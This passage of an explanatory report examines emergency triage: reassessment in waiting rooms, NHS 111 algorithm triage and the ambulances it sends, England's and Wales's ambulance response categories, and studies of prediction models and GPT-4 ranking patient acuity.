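Timed reassessment needs no equipment and covers everything a nurse can notice, including a patient who has gone quiet. Its weakness is the workload. If a hospital adopts a 30-minute interval without adding staff, its nurses will often miss the checks.

Continuous monitoring would remove the gaps between checks. A patient in the waiting room wears a sensor, and software uses the readings to calculate an early warning score, which adds points for each vital sign outside its normal range. The software alerts staff when the total is high. The evidence for these scores is mixed. *Systems for recognition and response to deteriorating emergency department patients*, a review, includes one study in which patients with a Modified Early Warning Score above 4 were more likely to die in the department, and others with conflicting results on whether patients who died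 had higher scores.

Old patients are a particular problem for this approach. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* covers 50,645 patients, of whom 2.4% died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. Those who did had a median heart rate of 86, against 80 for the others, and the median temperature was 36.5 °C in both groups. So at least half of the patients who were about to deteriorate had a heart rate well below the Emergency Severity Index's limit of 100. Median systolic blood pressure separated the groups better, at 120 against 139, but 120 is a healthy reading for most adults.

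False alarms would also be frequent. Suppose a score caught 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, which would be respectable. Among 1,000 such patients, it would find 19 of the 24 who deteriorate and raise about 195 false alarms, or ten for each real one. A monitor might do better by comparing patients with their own earlier readings, since a heart rate that climbs from 62 to 88 may mean more than a steady 95. That is a reason to try the approach, but the figures above do not test it.

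A senior clinician who watches the queue can use information that schedules and sensors handle poorly, such as a complaint that does not fit the patient's appearance. Staff in the Western Cape study valued a doctor who could spot green patients who should move up and decide which patients could safely come back the next day. But this evidence is staff opinion, and a department short of doctors must take this one away from treating patients.

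Departments that cannot do every check can choose which ones to do. Selva-Medrano and colleagues found that re-evaluation was more common among older patients and those with low oxygen, and suggest using such characteristics to decide whom to monitor. Age also appears to matter in Nguyen's Boston data, so a nurse with time for ten checks an hour would probably find more of the missed patients by starting with the oldest people in level 3 than by checking patients in order of arrival.

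## NHS 111: telephone triage by algorithm and the load it sends to ambulances

NHS 111 is England's free telephone line, open day and night, for people who have an urgent health problem that does not seem life-threatening or who don't know which service they need. It began in four pilot areas and has covered the whole country since 2014. According to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), people rang it 19.9 million times in the year to March 2026. A call-taker usually has one conversation, never sees the patient, and has to end the call by sending the patient somewhere, whereas a nurse in a waiting room can check a patient again after half an hour.

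These call-takers have no clinical qualifications. Practice Plus Group (2025), a company that runs 111 services, trains them for six weeks, less than half the time Swedish ambulance call-takers get. They use NHS Pathways, software that chooses the questions and then gives a disposition, meaning the kind of care the patient needs and how soon. Half of England's ambulance services use the same software for emergency (999) calls. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data July 2026* (2026) gives a median of 320 seconds for the questions and advice, across 111 and 999 calls combined.

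### How a call reaches its disposition

Suppose a woman rings with abdominal pain ten days after having her gall bladder removed. According to NHS Digital's *How it works*, the call-taker first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and whether the caller is reporting a well-known emergency such as a heart attack or stroke. Callers who name one of these conditions are often right, so the software assesses them immediately. If the answers are serious enough, the call-taker sends an ambulance and asks no more questions.

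The woman has none of these problems, so the call-taker opens a picture of the body, picks the abdomen and the main symptom, and works through questions that start with the most dangerous possibilities. As her answers rule out each danger, the questions move on to less serious ones, so a long call usually means a less urgent disposition.

Telephone triage errs on the side of caution when an answer is inconclusive. Suppose she says she felt faint this morning. A triage nurse could take her pulse and blood pressure, look at her colour and press on her abdomen. The call-taker can only ask questions, and the woman may not know whether she looks pale. Someone calling about a baby or a confused parent may know even less. Call-takers can ask a clinician for advice, and should do so if the caller cannot name a main symptom, but they aren't trained to judge that a doubtful answer is probably harmless.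 Questions about the dangerous possibilities come first, so a doubtful "yes" tends to end the call early with an urgent disposition.

*Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2012), a University of Sheffield report, describes two pilot callers who were sent an emergency ambulance for abdominal pain one to two weeks after an operation, one of them a gall bladder removal. Five clinicians listened to the recordings, and most thought both patients should instead have had a primary care assessment within four hours.

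### The first year in four pilot areas

The government hoped that 111 would move patients from ambulances and emergency departments to less costly urgent care. To test this, Turner and colleagues compared the four pilot areas with three areas that did not yet have 111. They used monthly counts for five services from two years before the launch to one year after, and adjusted for season, long-term trends and other local changes. The journal version, *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), covers 277,163 triaged calls from a population of 1.8 million.

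| Service | Change linked to 111 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance incidents (an ambulance reached the patient) | +2.9% | +1.0% to +4.8% |
| Calls to the ambulance service | +0.3% | −3.1% to +3.7% |
| Emergency department attendances | −0.1% | −3.8% to +3.7% |
| Urgent care centres and out-of-hours GPs | +2.5% | −3.5% to +8.5% |
| Calls to NHS Direct, the older helpline | −19.3% | −24.6% to −14.0% |

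Ambulance incidents rose by 24 for every 1,000 calls that 111 triaged (the report's summary gives 29). The service sent an ambulance for between 9% and 13% of calls, or about 90–130 per 1,000. On these figures, between a fifth and a quarter of those ambulances were additional, and the rest would have been sent anyway.

The number of ambulance calls, which includes requests from 111, hardly changed. Taken at face value, the pilots did not increase requests for an ambulance, but more of those requests led to an ambulance reaching the patient. This could be because 111 could send an ambulance without further triage, whereas some 999 calls end without one being sent. However, the confidence interval for calls is wide enough that they may have risen as much as incidents.

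The evidence for an increase is fairly fragile. Lincolnshire was the only pilot area with a statistically significant rise of its own (4.8%), and the estimate for Luton was a fall of 2.0%. Several control areas also reorganised their urgent care during the study, after saying they had no plans to. Since 2014 every part of England has had 111, so researchers can no longer compare areas with and without it.

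*NHS 111 increased ambulance call-outs*, a trade press report from Digital Health, quotes a spokesperson defending the service on the grounds that 20% of surveyed callers said they would have gone to an emergency department if 111 had not existed, while 111 recommended this in only 7% of triaged calls. If callers had acted accordingly, attendances would have fallen by 130 per 1,000 calls. Turner and colleagues estimated a fall of one per 1,000, with a confidence interval extending to a fall of 66. The spokesperson's comparison also omits ambulances, which often take patients to the same departments. Including the 9–13% of calls that ended with an ambulance, 111 sent 16–20% of callers towards hospital, close to the share who said they would have gone there anyway.

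### Where calls end now

In 2025/26, 111 gave 17.6 million dispositions. It sent an ambulance in 12% of cases, or about 5,700 times a day, and sent 7% of callers to a major or specialist emergency department. Another 43% were told to contact primary care and 9% to look after themselves. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026) counts 13.8 million contacts to ambulance control rooms in the same year. The 2.1 million ambulance dispositions from 111 equal about 15% of that total.

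NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) gives the latest full monthly figures. Of the calls triaged that month, 11.5% went to the ambulance service and 15.0% ended in a recommendation to attend an "emergency treatment centre", evidently a wider category than the departments counted in the 7%. The ambulance share was down slightly from 11.9% a year earlier and 13.2% in September 2018.

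### When a clinician asks again

Around half of callers go on to a second triage. A clinician, usually a nurse, rings them back and assesses them again with different software. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 such calls in north-west England to hospital records for the following 24 hours. The table counts a patient as urgent if triage said that they needed care within two hours. The sensitivity and specificity follow from the study's counts:

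| | Call-taker | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked urgent | 71% | 20% |
| Ranked urgent, share who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Sensitivity for going to an emergency department | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity | 30% | 87% |

Among these patients, call-takers had ranked as urgent 78% of those who went to an emergency department and 70% of those who did not, so their ranking did little to separate the two groups. These were harder cases than usual, because the first triage had already sent the clearest emergencies to ambulances and hospitals and given many minor cases self-care advice. Clinicians separated the two groups much better and had a higher threshold for calling a case urgent. In earlier research by the same team, clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for about 12%.

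Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally do this without putting patients at risk, because only 1.7% of all calls met either of their definitions of potential undertriage. But of the 3,000 or so patients whom the emergency department put in its two most urgent levels, clinicians had ranked 16.4% as able to wait more than six hours, compared with 5.3% for the call-takers. Some of these patients may have got worse after the call, and some may have followed advice to go to hospital if that happened, so not all of the 16.4% were errors. Even so, the comparison with the call-takers suggests that second triage, though more efficient, misses some additional urgent cases.

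Patients' rankings depended more on which clinician rang back than on their age or symptoms. Among patients later admitted, the odds of a low ranking differed about 16-fold between clinicians near the two ends of the range, after adjustment for the patients and the service. The odds were also 1.7 times as high in calls under five minutes as in calls of 10–15 minutes, and higher between midnight and 6 a.m.

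These results concern callers whom 111 had passed to urgent care providers. They do not show how safely clinicians could downgrade a disposition that would otherwise send an ambulance, where a wrong decision could do more harm. NHS Pathways has a separate module for clinicians to check call-takers' decisions, and they would probably find some of the ambulances unnecessary. In the Sheffield report, clinicians judged 53 calls and thought five had ended in too high a disposition, including three that called for an unnecessary ambulance.

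Checking all 5,700 ambulance dispositions a day at 12 minutes each would take 1,140 hours of clinicians' time, or about 150 full shifts, before any allowance for busy periods. Patients with real emergencies would also wait 12 minutes longer for an ambulance. It would be more sensible to exempt patients who are unconscious or struggling to breathe, and to review only the less urgent ambulance dispositions.

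### Callers who ignore the advice, and advice that was wrong

In the pilot areas, 86% of survey respondents said they had followed all of the advice, but fewer than half of the recipients returned the questionnaire. Compliance appears lower in hospital records. Sexton and colleagues cite *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021), which found that, among adults who called between 2013 and 2017, fewer than 70% of those referred to an ambulance or an emergency department then attended an emergency department. Some of the others may have ignored the advice, and ambulance crews may have treated some at home.

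The same study found serious cases among patients whom 111 had told to look after themselves. Within 48 hours, 11% of them went to an emergency department, where staff judged most to have urgent needs and admitted 37%. That is about 40 admissions for every 1,000 people given self-care advice. Some of those admitted will have become ill after the call or gone to hospital for another reason, but there were too many admissions for the cautious order of the questions to have eliminated undertriage.

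One pilot caller had a slow pulse, nausea, sweating and a history of heart trouble. The disposition was to see a GP the same day, and the GP's examination led to admission to a coronary care unit. The Sheffield clinicians agreed that the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department. They judged two other dispositions too low, including one for a child with a head injury. The sample cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers deliberately included 34 calls that showed signs of trouble, such as a dissatisfied caller. All eight wrong dispositions came from those calls and none from the randomly chosen ones.

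Some callers never get a disposition. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that callers hung up before speaking to a call-taker in nearly 3.7 million calls in 2022, or 18% of the total. NHS England counted 613,700 abandoned calls in 2025/26, or 3%, although it may have counted them differently.

### Why the uncertainty moves on

The people who write NHS 111's questions and answer its phones have more reason to fear missing an emergency than raising a false alarm. If 111 misses a heart attack, an investigator can use the recording of the call to find the question that went wrong. The consequences of sending an unnecessary ambulance fall on others, because the ambulance service pays for the journey and another patient waits longer.

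The threshold used for trauma, 1/(1 + R), can show how much this matters. Suppose a missed emergency is R times as bad as a needless journey, but the people who run 111 bear only a share s of the burden of the journey. Their own threshold is then s/(s + R). With R = 19, the right threshold for the health service as a whole is 5%, but if 111 bears a fifth of the burden, its threshold is about 1%. It will then send ambulances to all callers whose probability of an emergency is between 1% and 5%, although the health service would do better to direct those callers elsewhere.

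The poor specificity of the first triage fits this account, as do interviews and observations in which call-takers passed difficult decisions to clinicians. But call-takers' nervousness probably explains only a small part of the poor specificity. People can also answer the questions themselves on a website that the NHS says uses the same algorithm as the phone line. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that 10% of completed online sessions in April 2024 ended in an ambulance outcome, not far below the share by phone. Website users may differ from callers, but the similar figures suggest that most of the caution is in the algorithm.

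The designers of NHS Pathways do take false alarms into account. NHS Digital's blog post *NHS Pathways designing with clinical equity* describes how, for patients who measured their own oxygen levels during the pandemic, the team weighed the harm of sending too few ambulances against the harm of diverting them from other callers. The team chose to send an ambulance for readings of 92% or below and to ask further questions for readings of 93–94%. They may still give too little weight to the harm of needless ambulances.

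The alternative explanation is that the extra ambulances went to real emergencies. A free number that is easy to remember could reach seriously ill people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and sending them ambulances would be a benefit. Turner and colleagues' population survey found no increase in the share of people who had sought urgent care in the previous three weeks, which counts against this. But the survey could easily have missed such a small group. There were about 550 extra incidents a month among 1.8 million people, so even if all 28,071 respondents had lived in a pilot area after the launch, only about six would have had one of those ambulances in the three weeks.

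Two other findings favour caution as the main cause. An earlier evaluation of NHS Direct, which the public could also ring for advice, found no effect on ambulance use, so easier access to a helpline does not by itself seem to uncover hidden emergencies. If 111 had mainly uncovered neglected emergencies, more than 70% of the people it sent towards hospital would probably have arrived there. Neither finding is decisive, because the two helplines may have had different kinds of callers, and some of the people who never arrived may have been seriously ill but declined to go.

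Ambulance records could answer the question better. If crews find that patients referred by 111 are as ill as those who ring 999 with the same complaint, much of the extra load is probably previously unmet need. If crews more often leave the 111 patients at home after examining them, the algorithm's caution is the more likely cause.

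## Which emergency calls benefit from speed: the Ambulance Response Programme

When 111 sends an ambulance to someone who does not need one, another caller waits longer, and the harm this does depends on that caller's condition. England's ambulance standards used to take little account of this. Services had to reach the most urgent calls, known as Red 1 and making up about 3% of the total, within eight minutes, and the same target applied to Red 2, a further 40–45%.

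This left call-takers little time to find out what was wrong. Dispatchers often sent a vehicle before they knew the problem, or sent several in the hope that one would arrive in time, and then cancelled the rest. The first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a car that could not carry the patient to hospital. A limit of this kind also does not measure whether the patient survives, so a response that takes 8 minutes and 1 second counts as a failure even if the patient lives.

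NHS England set up the Ambulance Response Programme in 2015 to change these habits. It commissioned the University of Sheffield, whose researchers had studied the NHS 111 pilots, to evaluate the programme. The two main changes were to give call-takers more time to assess most calls before sending anyone and to replace the old categories with four new ones.

### A quick screen, then a slower assessment

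Under the new procedure, the call-taker begins with three quick questions about consciousness and breathing. If a man rings because his wife has collapsed, and she is unresponsive and not breathing normally, the dispatcher sends the nearest crew while the call-taker is still talking to him. The next caller has had stomach pain for two days but is awake and breathing, so the call-taker goes through the usual script, either NHS Pathways or the Medical Priority system, and has up to 240 seconds before the dispatcher must choose a vehicle.

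Taking longer to assess calls before dispatch can make ambulances arrive sooner, because fewer crews are sent to calls that do not need them. In the simplest queueing model, with one crew and calls arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the crew is busy. This ratio is 9 when the crew is busy 90% of the time and 5.7 at 85%, so a small cut in the crew's work shortens the average wait by more than a third. A service with many crews has shorter queues, but its waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

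*Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared six pilot services (London was considered separately) with four control services that kept the old procedure. The researchers followed trends from October 2014 to March 2016, and the formal trial began in October 2015. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, five did not change significantly and two got worse, both for low-priority calls. The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6%. All 12 measures of vehicle use improved, and the researchers estimated that services nationwide could free 10,243 vehicle responses a week.

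This is fairly strong evidence, because the control services faced the same winter and rising demand. The count of 23 out of 30 is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the indicators measure nearly the same thing and the researchers left out any worsening that the longer assessment made inevitable. The 10,243 is a projection from the pilots to all of England, and a service benefits only if other calls are waiting for those vehicles.

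The procedure's main danger is that the quick questions miss a cardiac arrest, and the patient then waits while the call-taker works through the script. In most services, staff identified about 75% of the most urgent calls and sent a vehicle before the full assessment began. Many of the others probably lost much less than four minutes, because the script also asks about breathing early. In a later phase, the service using the Medical Priority system identified calls with cardiac arrest codes in about 60 seconds on average.

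Turner and colleagues found no serious incidents attributed to the change. This is weaker evidence than the time series, because a patient harmed by a slower dispatch is counted only if staff notice the connection and report it. Staff would miss some of these cases because the death would look like a normal result of the emergency.

### Four categories and a different kind of target

Three services began testing new categories in April 2016. In the first version one category was so large that it gave dispatchers little help in choosing whom to reach first, so the programme revised it. England adopted the revised categories for all its ambulance services between July and November 2017, and NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* gives the standards:

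| Category | Calls it is meant for | Average response | 90% of calls within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening, needing immediate treatment or resuscitation | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Potentially serious, needing rapid assessment or urgent transport | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Urgent but not immediately life-threatening | 60 minutes (monitored, not a standard) | 2 hours |
| 4 | Less urgent | None | 3 hours |

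Unlike the old eight-minute limit, an average gives a service a reason to keep hurrying after the eighth minute. Like the Australasian hospital targets, the 90% standard sets no limit for the slowest tenth of calls. NHS England therefore recommended counting the calls that take two or three times as long as that standard. It also recommended that a defibrillator at the scene should no longer stop the clock.

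Official response times are shorter than callers' actual waits because the clock starts only when the call-taker has identified the problem or used up the time allowed for assessment. This took 27 seconds on average for Category 1 calls and about two minutes for Category 2.

In the trial, Category 1, the group that needed the fastest response, made up 6–11% of calls, far fewer than the old eight-minute group. Category 2 made up 42–56%, so about half of all calls were still in one middle category, much like level 3 of the Emergency Severity Index. After the national rollout, both categories were larger than planned, especially in services that used the Medical Priority system.

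The trial of the categories had no control group. Turner and colleagues would not say that the new model was better or worse than the old one, "only that it is different". They observed that performance held steady in the three trial services while it kept deteriorating in services using the old model, but the three had volunteered and may differ from the rest in many ways.

The longer standards also had an unplanned effect. Some low-priority callers who were told to wait rang again to ask when the ambulance would come, and these repeat calls may have made new callers wait longer for an answer. Services responded by giving call-takers a script that tells people what to expect.

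### Where minutes change survival

Speed matters most when the heart has stopped. BBC News' *Ambulance trial sees 814 calls in most urgent category* cites figures from NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines. Immediate chest compressions can double or quadruple survival, and a shock from a defibrillator within three to five minutes of collapse can raise survival to 50–70%. In Wales, fewer than 5% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital survive. Faster ambulances alone could not close that gap, because the 50–70% figure probably describes patients who collapsed near a defibrillator and had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct.

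Ambulances rarely arrive within five minutes even for these patients. In June 2026, according to the Welsh Government, the median response to suspected cardiac or respiratory arrests was 7 minutes 42 seconds. Call-takers identified the arrest after 2 minutes 57 seconds, instructions for compressions began after 4 minutes 7 seconds, and a defibrillator arrived after 6 minutes 31 seconds. Recognising the arrest a minute earlier could help as much as arriving a minute earlier, and it would benefit every one of these patients, however far they live from an ambulance station.

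For other emergencies, the evidence that speed helps is much weaker. Turner and colleagues say that ambulance services in many countries adopted time standards despite a lack of evidence that meeting them leads to good care. The study described earlier of heart attacks without chest pain estimated that sending an ambulance to every such patient would not have improved survival unless the crew also gave aspirin. Even for a torn aorta, judging by the death rates given earlier, a few minutes' delay causes far fewer deaths than the same delay in cardiac arrest.

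For a stroke, how soon a paramedic arrives matters less than how soon the patient reaches hospital, where a scan can show whether to give clot-dissolving drugs. A car that arrives in seven minutes does little good if the patient then waits an hour for an ambulance, though the old English standard would have counted that response as a success. Wales now measures the time from the call to arrival at hospital for strokes and major heart attacks.

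Ambulance records are a poor guide to the value of speed because staff reach the sickest people first, and hospital records are a poor guide to safe waiting times for the same reason. The English programme did not settle the value of speed either. NHS England found that the new standards changed ambulance arrival times very little for callers as a whole, so the absence of incidents attributed to the programme cannot show that slower responses would have been safe.

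The weak evidence also concerns differences of minutes in response time, so it does not show that people can safely wait for most of a day. *Call for ambulance delay action after deaths of women* (Newton, 2026) describes Janet Nixon, a 67-year-old in north Wales who fell at home in October 2025. Someone rang 999 at about midday and was told to expect help in three hours. Help arrived more than 17 hours after that first call, and she died of her injuries eight days later. The coroner did not find that the delay had killed her, but he warned that more people would probably die if such delays continued.

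The same reasoning applies to lights and sirens, which shorten part of the journey but make a collision more likely, so they are worth using when the minutes saved could change the patient's outcome. Denver has been responding to nearly all of its calls as emergencies. CBS Colorado's *Denver launches new pilot program to improve emergency response times* (2026) reports that in 2023, 2024 and 2025 ambulances there missed their target of reaching 90% of emergencies within nine minutes. In the city's new pilot, less serious calls do not get an emergency response at first, but fire crews who arrive before the ambulance can ask for a faster one. Results are due in 2027.

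### Ranking by the harm that delay adds

Suppose two people call at the same moment, when only one crew is free and the next will be free half an hour later. An 84-year-old woman has pneumonia and a 15% chance of dying within a month, which rises to 15.2% if she has to wait for the second crew. A 30-year-old man is having a severe allergic reaction to a wasp sting and has no adrenaline. His chance of dying is 1% if the first crew goes to him and 4% if he has to wait. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

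| Who gets the first crew | Her risk of death | His risk of death | Expected deaths per 100 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman with pneumonia | 15.0% | 4.0% | 19.0 |
| The man with the allergic reaction | 15.2% | 1.0% | 16.2 |

The woman is far more likely to die, so a ranking by severity would put her first. But the crew should go to the man, because delay adds three percentage points to his risk of death and only 0.2 to hers. Calls should be ranked by how much harm delay would add. Severity is a useful guide only because delay usually does more harm in more severe cases.

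A call-taker rarely knows the diagnosis, so the harm from delay has to be averaged over the possible diagnoses. Suppose that survival from cardiac arrest falls by five percentage points for each minute without treatment. If a call has a 2% chance of being a cardiac arrest, each minute of delay lowers the patient's expected survival by 0.1 points. For a patient who certainly has a torn aorta, the fall is about 0.03 points a minute, even at the upper estimate of 2% an hour. In the first minutes, delay is therefore more harmful when there is a small chance of cardiac arrest than when the patient certainly has a torn aorta. This is a good reason to begin every call with questions about consciousness and breathing and ask about other dangers later.

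The time that the crew will need matters as well. Let c be the harm that each minute of delay adds for a patient, and t the number of minutes the crew will spend on that patient. If the crew goes to patient A first, patient B waits an extra t_A minutes, at a cost of c_B × t_A. If it goes to B first, the cost is c_A × t_B. The crew should start with A when

c_A / t_A > c_B / t_B.

If two patients lose equally from each minute of delay, and one needs 30 minutes of treatment at home while the other needs a 90-minute trip to hospital, the crew should take the shorter job first. The English categories don't depend on t. This is sensible for cardiac arrest, where c is so large that t hardly matters, but among Category 3 calls it may increase the total harm from delay.

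The formula assumes that each minute of delay adds the same harm, which is often untrue. In an untreated cardiac arrest, nearly all the harm comes in the first minutes, and after half an hour another minute makes almost no difference. An old person lying on the floor after a fall may come to little harm in the first half hour but much more by the tenth hour, as cold, thirst and pressure on the muscles cause damage. Like green patients in a crowded Manchester department, this patient may never reach the front of the queue unless priority rises with the time waited.

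### Category 2 since the pandemic

Category 2 contains strokes, possible heart attacks and many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, and English services often miss its 18-minute standard by a wide margin. West Bridgford Wire's *EMAS response times improve but miss targets, board papers show* (2026) reports an average of 38 minutes 58 seconds in the East Midlands for 2025/26, with a peak of 49 minutes 43 seconds in January. The East of England did better. *East of England Ambulance Service cuts response times by six minutes* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the service met national targets for the first time since the pandemic, which probably means an interim target of about 30 minutes rather than the 18-minute standard.

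Much of the delay comes from hospitals. AACE's *National Ambulance Data* (2026) reports that the time crews lost in June 2026 while waiting more than 15 minutes to hand over patients was equivalent to taking 150 ambulances off the road around the clock. That is 3,600 hours a day. Even if each of the 10,243 responses a week that the Sheffield team hoped to free saved an hour of a crew's time, the gain would be only about 1,460 hours a day. Better ranking decides who waits for the remaining ambulances and saves some journeys, but it cannot replace that many crews.

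English services have also begun to review some Category 2 calls by telephone. A clinician rings back callers whose codes suggest a lower risk and decides whether they still need an ambulance so soon. If a caller would otherwise wait half an hour for an ambulance, a ten-minute conversation causes no delay, as long as the caller keeps their place in the queue until the clinician decides. If an ambulance is free, the same conversation delays help for a possible stroke by ten minutes. The review therefore makes most sense when the service is busiest. Its accuracy also matters. In the north-west English study of 111 calls, clinicians who rang patients back ranked as urgent only about half of those who went on to an emergency department.

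### Wales separates cardiac arrest from everything else

Wales kept the eight-minute target until 2025, requiring its ambulance service to reach 65% of "red" (immediately life-threatening) calls in that time. According to Haines's *Ambulance response target to be scrapped*, the service had last met the target in July 2020, and in January 2025 it reached 48% of 6,073 red calls in time. A committee of the Welsh parliament had questioned whether one time target could measure good care. Senedd Research's *Beyond the Blue Lights* (2025) reports that the committee also wanted finer distinctions among life-threatening calls.

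From 1 July 2025, a new purple category took the patients whose heart or breathing had already stopped, and red kept those at high risk of it, such as someone choking. In the first month, the service received 814 purple calls, 2.3% of the total, and 4,449 red ones. On 2 December 2025, three more categories replaced the old "amber" and "green". The amber group had made up about 70% of 999 calls, as Miles (2025), then the health minister, told the Welsh parliament, and it had put strokes and broken limbs together. By June 2026 the calls were spread like this:

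| Category | Example | Calls in June 2026 | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple: Arrest | Heart has stopped | 990 | 7 min 42 s (target 6–8 min) |
| Red: Emergency | Choking | 5,013 | 9 min 32 s (target 6–8 min) |
| Orange: Now | Suspected stroke | 12,448 | Under 90 min (no target) |
| Yellow: Soon | Abdominal pain | 4,926 | No target |
| Green: Planned | Chest infection | 1,518 | No target |

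Each category has measures suited to how its patients can be helped. For purple calls, the main measure is the share of patients crews tried to resuscitate who have a heartbeat again when they reach hospital. For strokes and major heart attacks, the measures include the time taken to reach hospital. For yellow and green calls, the service records how each case ended, for instance with treatment at home.

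Wales also sets the speed of the clinical assessment separately from the speed of the ambulance. Calls outside the purple and red groups get a screening code based on the Medical Priority system. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Shifting the Response Paradigm* explains that the code reflects how likely the call is to involve serious risk, but a clinician screens the call and chooses the final response category. For conditions that used to be in the red group, the clinician may listen to the call live. A cautious script can then flag many callers without sending each of them an ambulance, but this works only if clinicians are free to screen the calls promptly.

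The middle category, orange, is still too big. In June it held exactly half of the calls given one of the five colours. In March 2026, the Welsh Government's *Public accountability meeting follow up letter* (2026) recorded that calls were not yet spread across the categories as expected, and that the service saw room to reduce "default escalation" to more urgent responses. A month later the service added another such default. According to NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Ambulance Service Indicators*, a call now gets an orange response if the caller drops out before the system has assigned a priority. This is a reasonable precaution because the caller may have collapsed, but some of these callers will simply have hung up.

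So far, outcomes for patients look flat. The share of resuscitated patients with a heartbeat on arrival at hospital was 21.4% in July 2025, 20.4% in October and 20.3% in June 2026. Senedd Research described the first month's result as an improvement in survival, but many patients whose heartbeat is restored die later in hospital. Monthly figures also vary by chance. If crews attempted resuscitation on 250 people a month, an underlying rate of 20% could easily produce monthly figures between 15% and 25%. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Public Accountability Meeting Evidence Paper* (2026) says that the rate has been stable for two years, and that the gains in performance are slight because ambulances freed by the changes are reaching people who previously went without help.

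Responses to red calls have slowed, from a median of 8 minutes 49 seconds in October 2025 to 9 minutes 32 seconds in both June and September 2026. Separating out purple calls should have let crews go to them first, but their median response time was about seven and a half minutes in both October 2025 and September 2026. The categories may still have kept responses to purple calls from slowing too.

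The Welsh Government planned to make the system permanent from August 2026 if an evaluation succeeded. In late August, the initial report, by researchers at Edge Hill and Swansea universities, was still not due until November 2026, according to the NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Emergency Ambulance Performance* (2026). The researchers will have no Welsh control group because the whole country changed at once, and the commissioners warn that response figures from before July 2025 cannot be compared directly with later ones. Orange and yellow calls will be the hardest to evaluate, because the researchers would have to link ambulance and hospital records to learn whether the people who waited longest came to harm.

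## Software that assigns the triage level

Nurses, call-takers and paramedics apply criteria that people wrote, and people also designed the route that the NHS Pathways software takes through its questions. Two newer kinds of software work differently. Prediction models estimate a patient's risk from patterns in past visits. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read a description of the patient or talk with the patient, and answer in words.

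### Predicting what will happen to the patient

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction model that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. The software uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, known medical problems and five vital signs to estimate the probability of three events: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and may choose a different level.

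This keeps the two-part design of the Emergency Severity Index, but it replaces the count of resources with the chance of admission.

Such models rank patients well on past data. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. Four studies also compared a model directly with conventional triage, and the model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. But an AUC does not show how many patients a model would miss at the threshold a department chooses. Ashour and colleagues projected that, per 10,000 visits, software would prevent 12–38 missed critical illnesses and add 45–120 false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, that is three or four false alarms for each extra patient found, far fewer than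 many trauma systems accept. However, the projection depends on assumed base rates and thresholds, and the review found that few models had been properly tested outside the hospitals that supplied their data.

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, compared a model with nurses on new patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Nover and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 1.8 million past visits and tested it on 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* adds that the test covered seven hospitals and more than 500 nurses. Both the nurses and the model predicted which patients would be admitted:

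| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | about 89% |
| Missed admissions per 1,000 visits | about 69 | about 57 |
| False alarms per 1,000 visits | about 115 | about 89 |

The model's specificity and the last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy figures, which imply that about 20% of patients were admitted. The model made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the nurses, so it predicted admission better and did not just use a different threshold. Adding the nurses' predictions to its own did not improve it. Predicting admission helps a hospital plan its beds, but admission is the wrong outcome for triage because it is a poor measure of urgency.

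### Picking the sicker of two patients

In early tests, language models had an easier task than assigning a triage level. For *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 pairs of visits from 251,401 visits at a San Francisco hospital and asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 which patient in each pair was sicker. The model was given only the history from the physician's first note, without vital signs. Its answer counted as correct if it chose the patient to whom the nurse had given the more urgent level.

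GPT-4 chose the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a resident physician scored 86%. By design, the sample had as many easy comparisons, such as level 1 against level 5, as hard ones. Accuracy was 83% when weighted to the hospital's actual mix of levels. It was 75% for comparisons between levels 2 and 3, where most dangerous errors occur.

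The test also left out pairs of patients with the same level. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente put 61.4% of adults in level 3, so nearly four in ten random pairs there would be two level 3 patients. Nurses most need help choosing between two such patients, but the index has no right answer to test that choice against.

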